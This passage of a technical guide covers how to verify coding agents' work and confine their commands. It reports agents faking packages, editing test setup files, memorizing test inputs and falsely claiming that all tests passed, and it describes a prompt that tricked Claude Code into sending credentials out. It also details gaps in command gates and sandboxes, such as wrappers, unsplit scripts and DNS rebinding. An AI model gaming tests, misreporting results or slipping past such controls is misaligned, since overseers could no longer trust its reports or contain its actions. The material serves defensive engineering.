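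More recent models still cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. For anyone who relies on test results, the spread matters more than any one of them, because the same runs gave answers more than twenty times apart depending on which passes METR believed. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

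Matter's experiments closely resemble the integration test in the orders project. Agents had to set up projects that depended on a package they could not obtain, so the tests could pass only if the agents faked the package or changed the tests. In one harness, agents cheated in all 16 runs without a rule against this and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt. Some agents quoted the rule and then described the fake package as part of the expected setup.

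Agents cheated least when they were told the rule directly and given a tool that reported the problem and ended the run. Neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then cheated in any of 16 runs. The reporting tool had no effect without the rule. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Matter's samples were small, and the combination of rule and tool needed further changes before it worked in another harness. This kind of exit is easy to provide and reduces false passes, but it can't replace a check that the agent doesn't control.

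### The final run on a clean copy

The remedy is to keep the check's definition out of the agent's reach and have the controller produce the result that counts. The definition includes the test files, setup files such as `conftest.py`, the test runner's configuration, the build scripts, the list of exact package versions and the controller's own entry for the check.

1. Before the agent starts, the controller records the project's current commit and a hash of every file in the definition. It stores these where the agent cannot write.
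2. The agent works in its own copy. The sandbox can make the definition read-only there, or the agent can edit it freely on the understanding that its edits won't count in the final run.
3. When the agent finishes, the controller compares the hashes and separates changes to the product from changes to the definition. An added setup file counts as a change too.
4. The controller makes a fresh copy of the original commit, installs the packages from the original version list and applies only the product changes.
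5. It runs the named checks on this copy, inside the sandbox, with the original tests.
6. It records the exit code, the output and the result of each test, together with a hash of the change that it tested.
7. It accepts the change only if every expected test ran and passed. The model's statement that the tests passed is not part of the decision.

The fresh copy must not include the agent's environment. Matter graded each run in a fresh container but moved the agent's final state into it, including the fake packages, so they still passed. *HerAgent* (2026), a system that sets up projects automatically, starts from a clean container and replays only the recorded setup steps. This exposes setups that depended on a cached package, a temporary environment variable or an unrecorded command. A recorded step that creates a fake package would still work, so the controller should also flag any new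 module that has the same name as a declared dependency.

Pytest exits with 0 even when it skips every test, so the controller needs the expected number of tests as well as the exit code. Until version 0.8.1, IO Harness compiled the file under test together with the test, so the file could redefine the test's assertions or remove the test. An agent discovered this unprompted. The library now does not compile the two if they conflict, and it checks that the file's contents are still there.

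Python tests have a related weakness because the product's code runs in the same process as pytest and can interfere with it. For a web service, the controller can avoid this by running the service in one sandbox and sending it requests from another. Only text passes between the two, so the service can't pass a test by returning an object whose equality check always returns true.

A final run also needs a limit on attempts. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Madatha's system allows three automatic repair attempts before it calls a person, a default chosen without supporting measurements. For hidden final tests, the controller should return only the test names and results. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate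 submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong if the tests cover too little. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they often scored much lower on the hidden ones, and the worst gaps grew with the size of the program. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, because a program that was unfinished but involved no cheating would show a gap too.

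Memorized answers are sometimes easy to spot. *TestJack* (2026) describes a method for auditing benchmarks that compares the text and number constants in a code change with those in the tests, after which a person inspects the matches. A shared checksum is probably a sign of memorization, unlike a common value such as zero. A team can run this comparison without executing any code.

### When the tests have to change

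Many good changes include test edits. A repair should usually add a test for the fault, and a new feature may make an existing test's expected result wrong. Discarding every test edit would lose useful work, so the controller should run the proposed tests separately from the originals.

The controller runs each new test on the original code and again on the changed code. The test should fail on the original and pass on the changed code. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to the tests generated for training a small coding agent. A new test that passes on both versions may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the agent fixed anything.

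An edited or deleted test is harder to judge. If an original test fails on the changed code, either the change is wrong or the test is out of date, and no program can decide which without knowing what the user wants. The controller should show a person the old test, the proposed edit and the result of the original. Some edits only allow a test to run and don't change what it expects. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to separate these from edits to the expected behaviour, then replays the tests independently. Sorting edits this way could shorten a person's review, but letting the model approve them would be risky. Zhong and colleagues' monitoring models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the larger projects, and one accepted a false explanation about backward compatibility.

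### Tests that pass only some of the time

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code. If each of 200 tests fails by chance once in a thousand runs, the suite fails about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) even when the code is correct. Rerunning the suite until it passes can let faulty code through. If a repair has a timing fault that makes one test fail half the time, that test has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing at least once in three attempts.

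The controller should therefore fix the number of reruns in advance, keep every result, and report a mix of passes and failures as "unstable". It can then run the same test on the original code. If the test is unstable there too, the fault probably predates the agent's work. A person may exempt such a test. The list of exemptions should be part of the protected definition, because an agent that could add to it could excuse any failure.

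Agents also write flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of agent-written tests in open-source projects, identifies careless file access and calls with unpredictable results as a major cause. A named check can remove some of this variation by giving each run an empty temporary folder, a fixed time zone and a fixed random seed. Running a new test several times before accepting it will catch some of the remaining flakiness.

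### Quick runs and the final run in the orders project

While it works, the agent runs `tests/unit/test_orders.py` every few minutes and gets a result in seconds. It finds a loop that stops one order early, corrects it and adds a test for the last order. The integration test still can't import the missing package, so the agent writes a small stand-in for the package and edits `conftest.py` to replace the database with a list in memory. Everything now passes in the agent's own copy, and the model reports that all tests pass.

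The controller starts from the original commit and applies the corrected source file. It leaves out the stand-in and the edit to `conftest.py`, runs the original unit tests, and tries the new test on both versions of the code. Its record might look like this:

```
unit tests     exit 0; 212 expected, 212 passed
new test       original code: failed; changed code: passed
integration    could not run: package not installed
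set aside      tests/conftest.py (edited), one stand-in package
```

The repair is probably right, since the new test fails without it and the existing tests still pass. The integration test has produced no evidence yet, and the controller must not count "could not run" as a pass. The final run needs escalations for the real package and a disposable database to get a result. Without them, the run ends with this record and the change waits for a person.

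## Writing command rules and reading commands correctly

The controller writes the commands for its named checks itself, so it does not need to interpret them. Most commands the agent uses while it works arrive as lines of text from the model, and the policy gate checks each line against rules before any process starts. Each rule pairs a pattern with a verdict, such as "ask before any command that begins with `pip install`".

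### The decision as a function

The gate's answer should depend on four inputs and nothing else:

```
decide(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny
```

The tool and the arguments come from the model. The state is what the controller itself has recorded, such as the working directory, the current mode, the grants in force and whether anyone is present. The policy is the list of rules, with a default for commands that no rule matches. Jin and colleagues propose judging an action on similar inputs, plus where the tool came from. The model's explanation of why it needs the command is not an input. The same inputs always produce the same verdict, so a team can log them and replay any unexpected decision.

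Once the permission floor's refusals have run, the gate handles a shell line in five steps:

1. Split the line into the separate commands it would run.
2. Compare each command with every rule and collect the verdicts of the rules that match.
3. Keep the strictest verdict for each command. Deny is stricter than ask, and ask is stricter than allow.
4. If no rule matched a command, give it the default.
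5. Return the strictest verdict among all the commands.

In symbols, with allow < ask < deny, let R(c) be the set of verdicts from the rules that match command c, and let d be the default:

v(c) = max R(c) if any rule matches c, and d otherwise

V = max(v(c₁), …, v(cₙ))

Suppose the agent sends `ruff check . && pytest tests/unit && git push`. Ruff is a Python linter, and `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded. If the policy allows the first two commands and denies pushes, the verdict for the line is V = max(allow, allow, deny) = deny, and nothing on the line runs. The default applies only to commands that no rule matches. If a default of "ask" counted as a matching rule for every command, the gate could never allow anything, because "ask" outranks "allow".

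When the strictest verdict always applies, the order of the rules doesn't matter, so merging several rule files cannot weaken a refusal. But nobody can write an exception to a refusal either. In Anthropic's example, from documentation dated 25 November 2026, a rule that denies every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names that exact command. To permit one command from a family, the rule author has to leave the rest of the family to the default verdict.

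The default therefore matters. TanStack's library for running coding agents in sandboxes defaults to "ask". Its documentation page, *Policy*, suggests "allow" for trusted development work and "deny" for untrusted or production runs. In an unattended run, "ask" has the same effect as "deny" unless a reviewing model can answer.

### Prefix rules in Codex

A Codex rule contains a pattern of words that a command must begin with. Codex compares the pattern with the command's argument list one element at a time, and an element of the pattern can list alternatives. For example, OpenAI's own rules, published in May 2026, allow `kubectl` (a tool for managing clusters of servers) when the next word is `get`, `describe` or `logs`. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the rule language as of June 2026 and marks it as experimental.

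The orders project might use these rules:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "A person pushes after the final checks.",
    match = ["git push", "git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["pip", "install"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["pip install -r requirements.txt"],
    not_match = ["pip list"],
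)
```

"Forbidden" and "prompt" are Codex's words for deny and ask. The `match` and `not_match` lines are tests inside the policy file. Codex runs them when it loads the rules, which exposes a misspelt pattern before anyone relies on it. They can also record a rule's limits. One of OpenAI's examples shows that a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request, does not match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. These tests cover only commands the author thought of. For any other command, `codex execpolicy check` prints the matching rules and the strictest decision.

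The file contains no rules for Ruff or pytest because "allow" in a Codex rule lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. In its default mode, Codex already runs commands inside the sandbox without asking. An allow rule for pytest would remove the sandbox from the command that most needs one. A rule with no `decision` line also defaults to "allow", so an author who forgets that line grants the widest permission.

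### Patterns in Claude Code

A Claude Code rule is a pattern for the text of the whole command. Similar rules for the orders project, which here also has a small JavaScript front end, might look like this:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(ruff check *)",
      "Bash(pytest tests/unit *)",
      "Bash(pytest tests/unit/*)",
      "Bash(npm run build)"
    ],
    "ask":  ["Bash(pip install *)"],
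    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the name of the shell tool. A star stands for any text, including spaces, and a pattern without a star matches one exact command. The policy needs two pytest rules because the first requires a space or nothing after `unit`, so it does not cover running one test file by its path. The first rule also allows `pytest tests/unit tests/integration`, which is probably unintended.

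A star near the start of a pattern allows much more. `Bash(git * main)` accepts any git subcommand and any option before it, including an option that makes git run another program. As of November 2026, Claude Code warns about this pattern at startup. Such warnings catch a few known mistakes, whereas Codex's inline tests check whether a rule does what its author intended.

Patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are unreliable. For example, Anthropic notes that a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub addresses doesn't match if the command has an extra option or keeps the address in a variable. Anthropic advises denying tools like `curl` in the shell, letting the agent fetch pages through a separate tool that checks the domain, and backing this up with the sandbox's network limits.

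In Claude Code, "allow" means only that the command runs without a prompt, and a separate setting controls the sandbox, so a team that uses both products can't copy its rules from one to the other. TanStack's library tries to translate a single policy for several harnesses. If it can't express a rule in a harness's settings, it skips the rule with a warning and the run continues. If a policy allows everything except a list of denied commands, the list has no effect on Codex or on Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and the sandbox is the only protection left. Codex has "forbidden" rules of its own, but the library maps policies to Codex's approval and sandbox settings instead. A translator should refuse to start a run if it can't express a deny rule, because skipping that rule removes a protection, while skipping an allow rule only adds a prompt.

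### When the gate and the shell disagree about a line

Before the shell starts a command, it replaces variables with their values, runs any nested commands and inserts their output, expands file patterns and sets up redirections. The gate has only the original text. If it parses that text differently from the shell, it checks a different command from the one that runs. For example, a gate that splits commands at `&&` but not at line breaks would treat two commands on separate lines as one and judge both by the first.

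Approving a command requires knowing exactly what will run, but refusing one requires only noticing that something forbidden might. Joshi argues that a single reading can't do both, and describes a design with two readers. The strict reader either returns the exact list of commands or fails. The broad reader returns every command the line might run, even if some never would.

Let C be the set of commands that the shell will actually run. Whenever the strict reader returns a set S, S must equal C. The broad reader's set B must contain all of C and may contain more. The gate then decides as follows:

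1. If any command in B matches a deny rule, deny.
2. If any command in B matches an ask rule, ask.
3. If the strict reader gave up, ask, or deny if that is the default.
4. Otherwise, combine the verdicts for the commands in S as before.

An error in the broad reader can let a forbidden command past step 1, but the strict reader must still approve the command before it can run without confirmation. An error in the strict reader is more serious because no later step in the gate would catch the command.

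The strict parser should accept a short list of forms and leave everything else unparsed. Joshi compares this with a list of unsafe syntax, which approves by default any syntax its author forgot. Codex uses a short list of accepted forms, splitting a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard, a nested command or a loop, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as one shell call. A rule that allows `git add` therefore can't approve such a script.

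However, this also weakens Codex's refusals. When a push is part of a script that Codex doesn't split, the argument list begins with `bash`, so the rule that forbids `git push` doesn't match. What happens next depends on the sandbox and the approval policy. In the default mode the sandbox has no network access, so a push to a remote server would still fail.

Claude Code applies deny and ask rules more broadly than allow rules. A command can begin by setting an environment variable, and some variables change what the program does. An allow rule matches such a command only if the variable is on a list of harmless ones, while a deny or ask rule matches whatever the variable is. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested inside other commands or loops. When Claude Code can't fully parse a line, it asks for approval instead of treating the line as read-only. However, Anthropic warns that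 a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because a command can start the same program in another form, such as by its full path.

Reading shell lines exactly is difficult. Joshi requires that a command run without user approval only if the strict reader interprets every character as every supported shell would, but his own harness did not meet this requirement. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses and lists permission checks based on command syntax among the patterns in them. Codex parses scripts with tree-sitter, a widely used parsing library. Using a library saves a team from writing its own parser, but the library has its own bugs.

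Reading commands strictly also causes more approval requests for odd but harmless commands. If every redirection requires approval, people get used to clicking "yes". Joshi suggests automatically approving only redirections that discard output or send one output stream into another. Claude Code checks the target file against its file rules, as if the agent had asked to edit or read that file directly.

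### Five kinds of command that are hard to judge

Compound commands are lines that contain several commands. Claude Code runs such a line without asking the user only if every part is allowed, and any part can cause it to ask or refuse. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes the same behaviour in another coding agent. Checking each part separately can miss risks that come from the combination. For example, changing directory and then running a git command can run scripts that belong to the other directory's repository, so Claude Code asks about this combination even if both parts are read-only. A gate therefore needs a few rules that apply to whole lines.

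Command substitution inserts the output of one command into another, so the gate can't check the finished command before the nested one runs. The strict reader should stop parsing, and the broad reader should check the nested command against the deny and ask rules. A command name held in a variable poses a similar problem, but there may be no nested command to check.

Wrappers are programs that run the command they receive as an argument. Claude Code removes a fixed set of simple wrappers before it matches rules, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. It doesn't remove tools that run a command in a prepared environment, such as `npx` and `docker exec`, so a rule that allows one of these tools with any arguments allows every command the tool can run. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each combination of tool and inner command.

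Inline code is a program written in the command itself, for an interpreter such as Python. Splitting the shell line correctly does not show what that program does, and Joshi's two readers do not analyze the program. The gate should treat inline code as unknown code and either ask before running it or confine it in a sandbox.

Some commands appear to be read-only but load configuration that names another program to run. `git status` is one of them, and a repository sent by a stranger may supply the configuration. Joshi counts a version-control command as read-only only if it meets four conditions:

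- No option points it to another folder or configuration.
- The line does not change directory.
- The line does not first create the version-control tool's own storage files.
- Neither the folder nor its parents contain a bare repository (one without working files) or an unverified link to a repository stored elsewhere.

Codex's "untrusted" mode runs only known safe reads without asking. According to OpenAI, it requires approval for git commands with options that write output or override the configuration. OpenAI's own `kubectl` rules allow reads outside the sandbox, but a `kubectl` configuration file can name a program that `kubectl` runs to get login credentials, so these rules are safe only if the agent can't change the configuration or choose a different one.

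### Passing a program and a list of arguments

A harness can avoid many of these problems by not using a shell. The tool then takes the name of a program and a list of arguments, and the harness passes both directly to the operating system. The same text has a different effect in each case:

```
shell line:     pytest tests/unit && git push
argument list:  ["pytest", "tests/unit", "&&", "git", "push"]
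```

If a command joins `pytest` and `git push` with `&&`, a shell runs the tests and, if they pass, pushes. Without a shell, pytest treats `&&`, `git` and `push` as test file names and reports that it can't find them. Variables and nested commands also stay as literal text, so the gate checks the same argument list that the operating system receives.

The list form does not help with wrappers, inline code, configuration that names a program, or lists whose program is itself a shell. The gate should send any call that runs a shell to the strict and broad readers. The model also has to use several calls for what was one line with pipes or redirections, but this matters little for verification commands, which seldom need them. A harness can offer the list form for routine checks and keep the shell tool, with more approval prompts, for other work.

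### Eight commands and their verdicts

This table applies the Claude Code rules above to eight commands in the orders project, with the default set to "ask" and the sandbox on.

| Command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Allow | Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands includes it. |
| `ruff check .` | Allow | An allow rule matches, and Ruff parses the source without executing it. |
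| `pytest tests/unit` | Allow | An allow rule matches. The command executes project code, so this verdict depends on the sandbox. |
| `npm run build` | Allow | The exact rule matches. The command runs whatever `package.json` defines as `build`, so it needs the sandbox too. |
| `python -c "…"` | Ask | No rule matches, and the gate can't tell what the Python code does. |
| `pip install -r requirements.txt` | Ask | An ask rule matches. The installation needs the network and may run scripts from the packages. |
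| `pytest tests/unit && git push` | Deny | A deny rule matches the push, so the tests don't run either. |
| `rm -rf build` | Ask | No rule matches. The path is relative, so what it deletes depends on the working directory. |

When the gate denies a command that combines tests with a push, its message should identify the push as the reason so that the model can run the tests alone. If the message is only "denied", the model might treat all testing as forbidden.

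If the agent often deletes the build folder, a rule allowing that exact command will stop the repeated requests for approval, but allowing every `rm -rf` command would be reckless. The gate should also use the state input to check that the working directory is the project's root.

Asking for approval before running inline Python gives less protection than it seems to, because the agent could put the same code in a test file and run it with pytest, which the policy allows. Asking may still catch an overeager agent about to try something quick on a database. But in a sandbox strict enough for the tests, inline code can't do anything that a test couldn't, so a team could reasonably allow it without asking.

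Codex's default mode would ask for approval less often. It would run every command in the table inside the sandbox without asking, including the inline Python and the deletion, except for the installation and the push.

### Why a rule can't limit a test runner

The command `pytest tests/unit` can run different code each time, but any rule based on its text gives every run the same verdict. A more careful parser can't solve this because the gate already parses the command correctly.

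Claude Code's rules about files also apply to shell commands that it recognizes, such as `cat`, but Anthropic states that they don't cover a script that opens a file itself, as a test can.

If a gate also checked file contents, for example by requesting approval again whenever a test file changed, it would request approval for almost every test run, because the agent changes files before almost every run. Rules about test commands can't replace sandbox limits, but they are still useful for avoiding needless approval requests and for choosing which limits a command gets.

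People write very broad rules. According to Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 49.5% of Claude Code users had written a shell allow rule, and nearly all of them had at least one that permits arbitrary code. If the figures are all shares of active command-line users, as the wording suggests, only about 1.5% of users had written allow rules and kept them narrow. 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of user-written rules.

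A broad allow rule is a particular problem in auto mode, where permission rules apply before the reviewing model sees a command. Any command that a rule allows skips review, so a rule allowing all Python commands would exempt anything the agent can write in Python. Auto mode therefore suspends such rules. It leaves the settings file unchanged, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

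Narrower allow rules stay in force in auto mode. Anthropic's published examples of rules that auto mode sets aside do not include test runners, so a team should assume that a rule for pytest still applies and lets tests run without review. The sandbox is then the only limit on what the test code can do.

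## Confining each command in a sandbox

Once the policy gate has let `pytest tests/unit` start, the test process has to make system calls to open a file, connect to a database or start another program. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox changes which of these requests succeed.

### How Linux and macOS confine a process

Linux can give a process its own version of things that processes normally share, such as the folder tree, the list of running processes and the network. Each private version is a namespace. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them, without administrator rights. Codex and Claude Code both use it on Linux. For the unit tests in the orders project, a call written by hand might look like this:

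```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --ro-bind /opt/orders-env /opt/orders-env \
      --bind /work/orders /work/orders \
      --ro-bind /work/orders/.git /work/orders/.git \
      --tmpfs /tmp --proc /proc --dev /dev \
      --unshare-all --die-with-parent \
      --clearenv --setenv TZ UTC --chdir /work/orders \
      /opt/orders-env/bin/pytest tests/unit
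```

`--bind` makes a folder visible and writable, and `--ro-bind` makes it visible but read-only. Later options override earlier ones, so a later `--ro-bind` keeps `.git` read-only inside a writable project. No option mounts the programmer's home folder, so the tests can't see the login keys or the staging password. `--unshare-all` gives the command a network with no outside connection. *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026) traces how Codex turns its own path rules into the same kind of mounts, placing `/dev/null` over anything the command may not read.

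Bubblewrap works only if ordinary users can create namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict by default. Following the instructions in OpenAI's *Sandbox* lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (June 2026) tells the administrator to exempt only bubblewrap, which is the better choice.

Seccomp filters system calls. The kernel checks each call's number and simple arguments against a list and refuses forbidden calls. A filter can block a whole kind of request, such as opening a network connection, but it can't read the file name that a call points to, so it can't block access to specific files by name. Codex uses seccomp together with bubblewrap. In Claude Code, the filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, the special files that programs on one machine use to communicate, such as the one through which Docker receives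 commands.

Landlock lets a Linux process without administrator rights give up access to folders and TCP ports for itself and its children. The process still sees the ordinary folder tree, but the kernel blocks any access the rules don't permit. Landlock doesn't cover UDP, the protocol most name lookups use.

Seatbelt is the macOS equivalent. A profile lists operations and paths, and macOS applies it when the command starts. A profile can allow everything except what is listed as dangerous, which breaks few tools but leaves many gaps in protection, or it can deny everything except what is listed as needed. Joshi calls the deny-by-default form strong but warns that it breaks name lookup, databases and connections to container services.

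### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container combines namespaces and seccomp with its own set of system files and with control groups, a Linux feature that limits memory and processor time. It still uses the host's kernel, so a serious kernel bug could let a process escape. gVisor adds a second kernel between the process and the host kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a hypervisor separates it from the host.

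In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) compare several of these mechanisms with a sandbox they wrote. They don't say how they measured the start-up times for bubblewrap, gVisor and Firecracker (a lightweight virtual machine), so those figures are only a rough guide.

| Mechanism | What it enforces | What the command shares with the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces with bubblewrap | Which files, processes and networks exist for the command | The kernel and any mounted folders | About 30 ms |
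| Seccomp and Landlock, as Sandlock combines them | Which system calls, folders and TCP ports it can use | The kernel and the visible folder tree | About 6 ms |
| Seatbelt | Which operations it can perform on which paths, and its network access | The macOS kernel and the visible folder tree | Not in the comparison |
| Container (Docker without root) | A separate set of files, processes and networks, with resource limits | The kernel and any mounted folders | About 300 ms |
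| gVisor | System calls, through a second kernel | A small part of the host kernel, and mounted folders | About 200 ms |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | A separate kernel and virtual hardware | The hypervisor and any mounted folders | About 100 ms |

Besides taking time, stronger isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the virtual machine around Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. At first the whole agent ran inside the machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't inspect activity inside the machine, and exporting logs afterwards doesn't replace live monitoring.

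### Sandlock's division of work

Sandlock tries to keep the low cost of kernel rules while also handling decisions that depend on what a program does as it runs:

1. Sandlock turns rules that it can settle in advance, such as readable folders and forbidden system calls, into Landlock and seccomp rules. The kernel enforces them with no further help.
2. When a decision depends on a value known only at run time, such as the address of a connection, seccomp pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox.
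3. The supervisor allows the call, refuses it or performs it on the program's behalf.
4. If neither layer can check an operation reliably, Sandlock refuses it.

Step 3 has to avoid a race. One thread of a program could ask to connect to a permitted address, and another thread could overwrite that address in memory after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel reads it. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses that same copy to make the connection itself.

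On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the command from start to finish. For an agent that runs 200 short commands, that comes to one second with Sandlock and nearly a minute with Docker. The difference matters much less for a test suite that takes ten seconds. Redis, a database server, ran as fast under Sandlock as without a sandbox, but at about 76% of that speed under Docker. A short exchange of messages took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when Sandlock's supervisor had to make the connection.

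Wang and Zheng evaluated their own product, Sandlock, and call the evaluation preliminary. They tested confinement with ten cases, and all behaved as intended. Python, Node, `make` and pytest ran unmodified once they had their temporary folders. Sandlock relies on the kernel and doesn't defend against bugs in it. For hostile programs from several customers on one machine, they recommend a small virtual machine.

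### A profile for the orders project

A profile is the list of limits for a command or a group of commands. Codex's defaults are a reasonable starting point. As of May 2026, commands in its default mode can write to the project and to temporary folders and can't use the network. Inside the project they can't change `.git`, or the `.codex` and `.agents` folders, which hold agent configuration. A named permission profile, a feature that OpenAI still marked as beta in July 2026, can be stricter:

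```
default_permissions = "orders-tests"

[permissions.orders-tests.filesystem]
":minimal"        = "read"
":tmpdir"         = "write"
"/opt/orders-env" = "read"

[permissions.orders-tests.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"."        = "write"
".git"     = "read"
".codex"   = "read"
".agents"  = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.orders-tests.network]
enabled = false
```

Codex ignores permission profiles if any configuration file it loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, unless an administrator has made the profiles compulsory. A team should remove the old setting before relying on permission profiles.

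The first entries set what a command may read. `:minimal` covers the system files that common tools need, and the tests also need the project's installed packages. Claude Code instead lets a sandboxed command read the whole computer except for certain denied folders, which is less safe than listing what a command may read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) said that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", but the June 2026 documentation warns that the default still lets commands read `~/.ssh`. The earlier statement therefore depends on the network limits, which would stop a test from sending out any keys it read.

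The tests need write access to the project and a temporary folder. When rules overlap, Codex applies the one with the more specific path. If the paths are the same, "deny" overrides "write", and "write" overrides "read". On Linux, Codex looks for files matching the `.env` pattern before the sandbox starts, so it would probably miss one that a command creates later. It is better to keep the staging password out of the project.

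Path rules must also cover changes to the paths themselves. Joshi requires any profile that denies access to a path to also deny creating, renaming or removing that path and its parent folders, even if they don't exist yet. Otherwise a command might move a secret file into a folder it is allowed to read. A profile that permits writing only in the project and the temporary folder prevents most such moves, because moving a file out of a folder counts as writing to that folder.

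The protected paths inside the project hold files that other programs trust. Git runs the scripts in `.git/hooks` and can run programs named in its configuration, so a test that changed either could have its own code run the next time the programmer used git in an ordinary terminal. As of October 2026, Anthropic protects a longer list in Claude Code, which includes shell startup files, editor settings and the files that would turn the project folder into a bare git repository. Users can lift this protection only by switching off file isolation completely, not with an allow rule. Vaughan wrote in April 2026 that Codex's protected paths also stay protected whatever the policy, but according to OpenAI's July documentation, a profile can override the protection of `.codex`. A new profile should extend the built-in `:workspace` profile or name the protected folders itself, as this one does.

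The unit tests need environment variables but no network access. As of June 2026, commands in Claude Code's sandbox by default inherited the environment of the process that started them, including any credentials. Hiding `~/.aws` does little to protect a key stored there if the same key is also in an environment variable. The controller's named check for the unit tests passes only `TZ`, and other commands should get a similarly short list of variables.

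Credentials should have their own limits, as an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026 shows. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but asked it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training couldn't help much because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic are effective in such a case.

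If a test has to sign in to a real service, the sandbox can keep the real token from it. As of October 2026, Claude Code can give the test a random value instead, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real token in requests to the hosts the user has listed for it. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. Masking only the secret part of a file also carries a risk, because by default the command can read the real file if the pattern that should find the secret matches nothing. Blocking the whole file is safer unless a test needs it.

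Restricting paths and hosts does not stop a test from looping forever or filling the memory. The controller's five-minute limit should stop every process that the test started, and a separate process namespace makes this easy because ending its first process ends all the others. Control groups count the memory that a group of processes actually uses. Sandlock instead adds up the address space that a program requests, so its cap also counts memory that the program reserves but never uses. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for careless code, but they recommend control groups against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the machine's resources.

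### Sending network traffic through a proxy

The integration test and the package installation need some network access. An address filter in the kernel is too crude for this because thousands of sites can share one address. Claude Code and Codex send traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the command's behalf. In Claude Code on Linux this works as follows:

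1. The command starts in a network namespace whose only way out is a relay to the proxy.
2. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tell pip, npm, curl and many other tools where to send requests.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the lists of allowed and denied destinations.
4. It looks up the hostname and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses.
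5. It makes the connection, or returns an error that names the refused host.

A program that ignores the variables fails because it has no route around the proxy. The list of allowed hosts starts empty, and the user can choose whether a request to an unlisted host triggers a question or an immediate refusal.

In Codex, the proxy is a separate feature that is off by default. OpenAI notes that if someone turns the network on without the proxy, commands have unrestricted network access. Turning on the proxy while the network is off has no effect.

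A sandbox needs both filesystem and network limits. With open network access, a test could send out any file it can read. With unlimited write access, it could change a shell startup file or a program that the user runs later, which would then run with full network access. Anthropic advises teams that loosen one set of limits to check that the change doesn't undo a restriction in the other.

### What an allowed destination leaves open

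A hostname can lead to different addresses at different times. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of an allowed name points it at a public server and then, after the check, at a service inside the company's network. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses but describes its check as best-effort. Sandlock looks up each name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address until the command ends. This prevents the attack, but it rules out wildcards such as `*.example.com` and could break a long run if the service's address changes.

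Encryption can also hide a request's real destination from the proxy. The proxy receives a hostname from the program, but the encrypted part of the request may name a different site, and some large hosting services will forward the request there. A proxy can detect this only by decrypting the traffic, which requires the programs in the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate.

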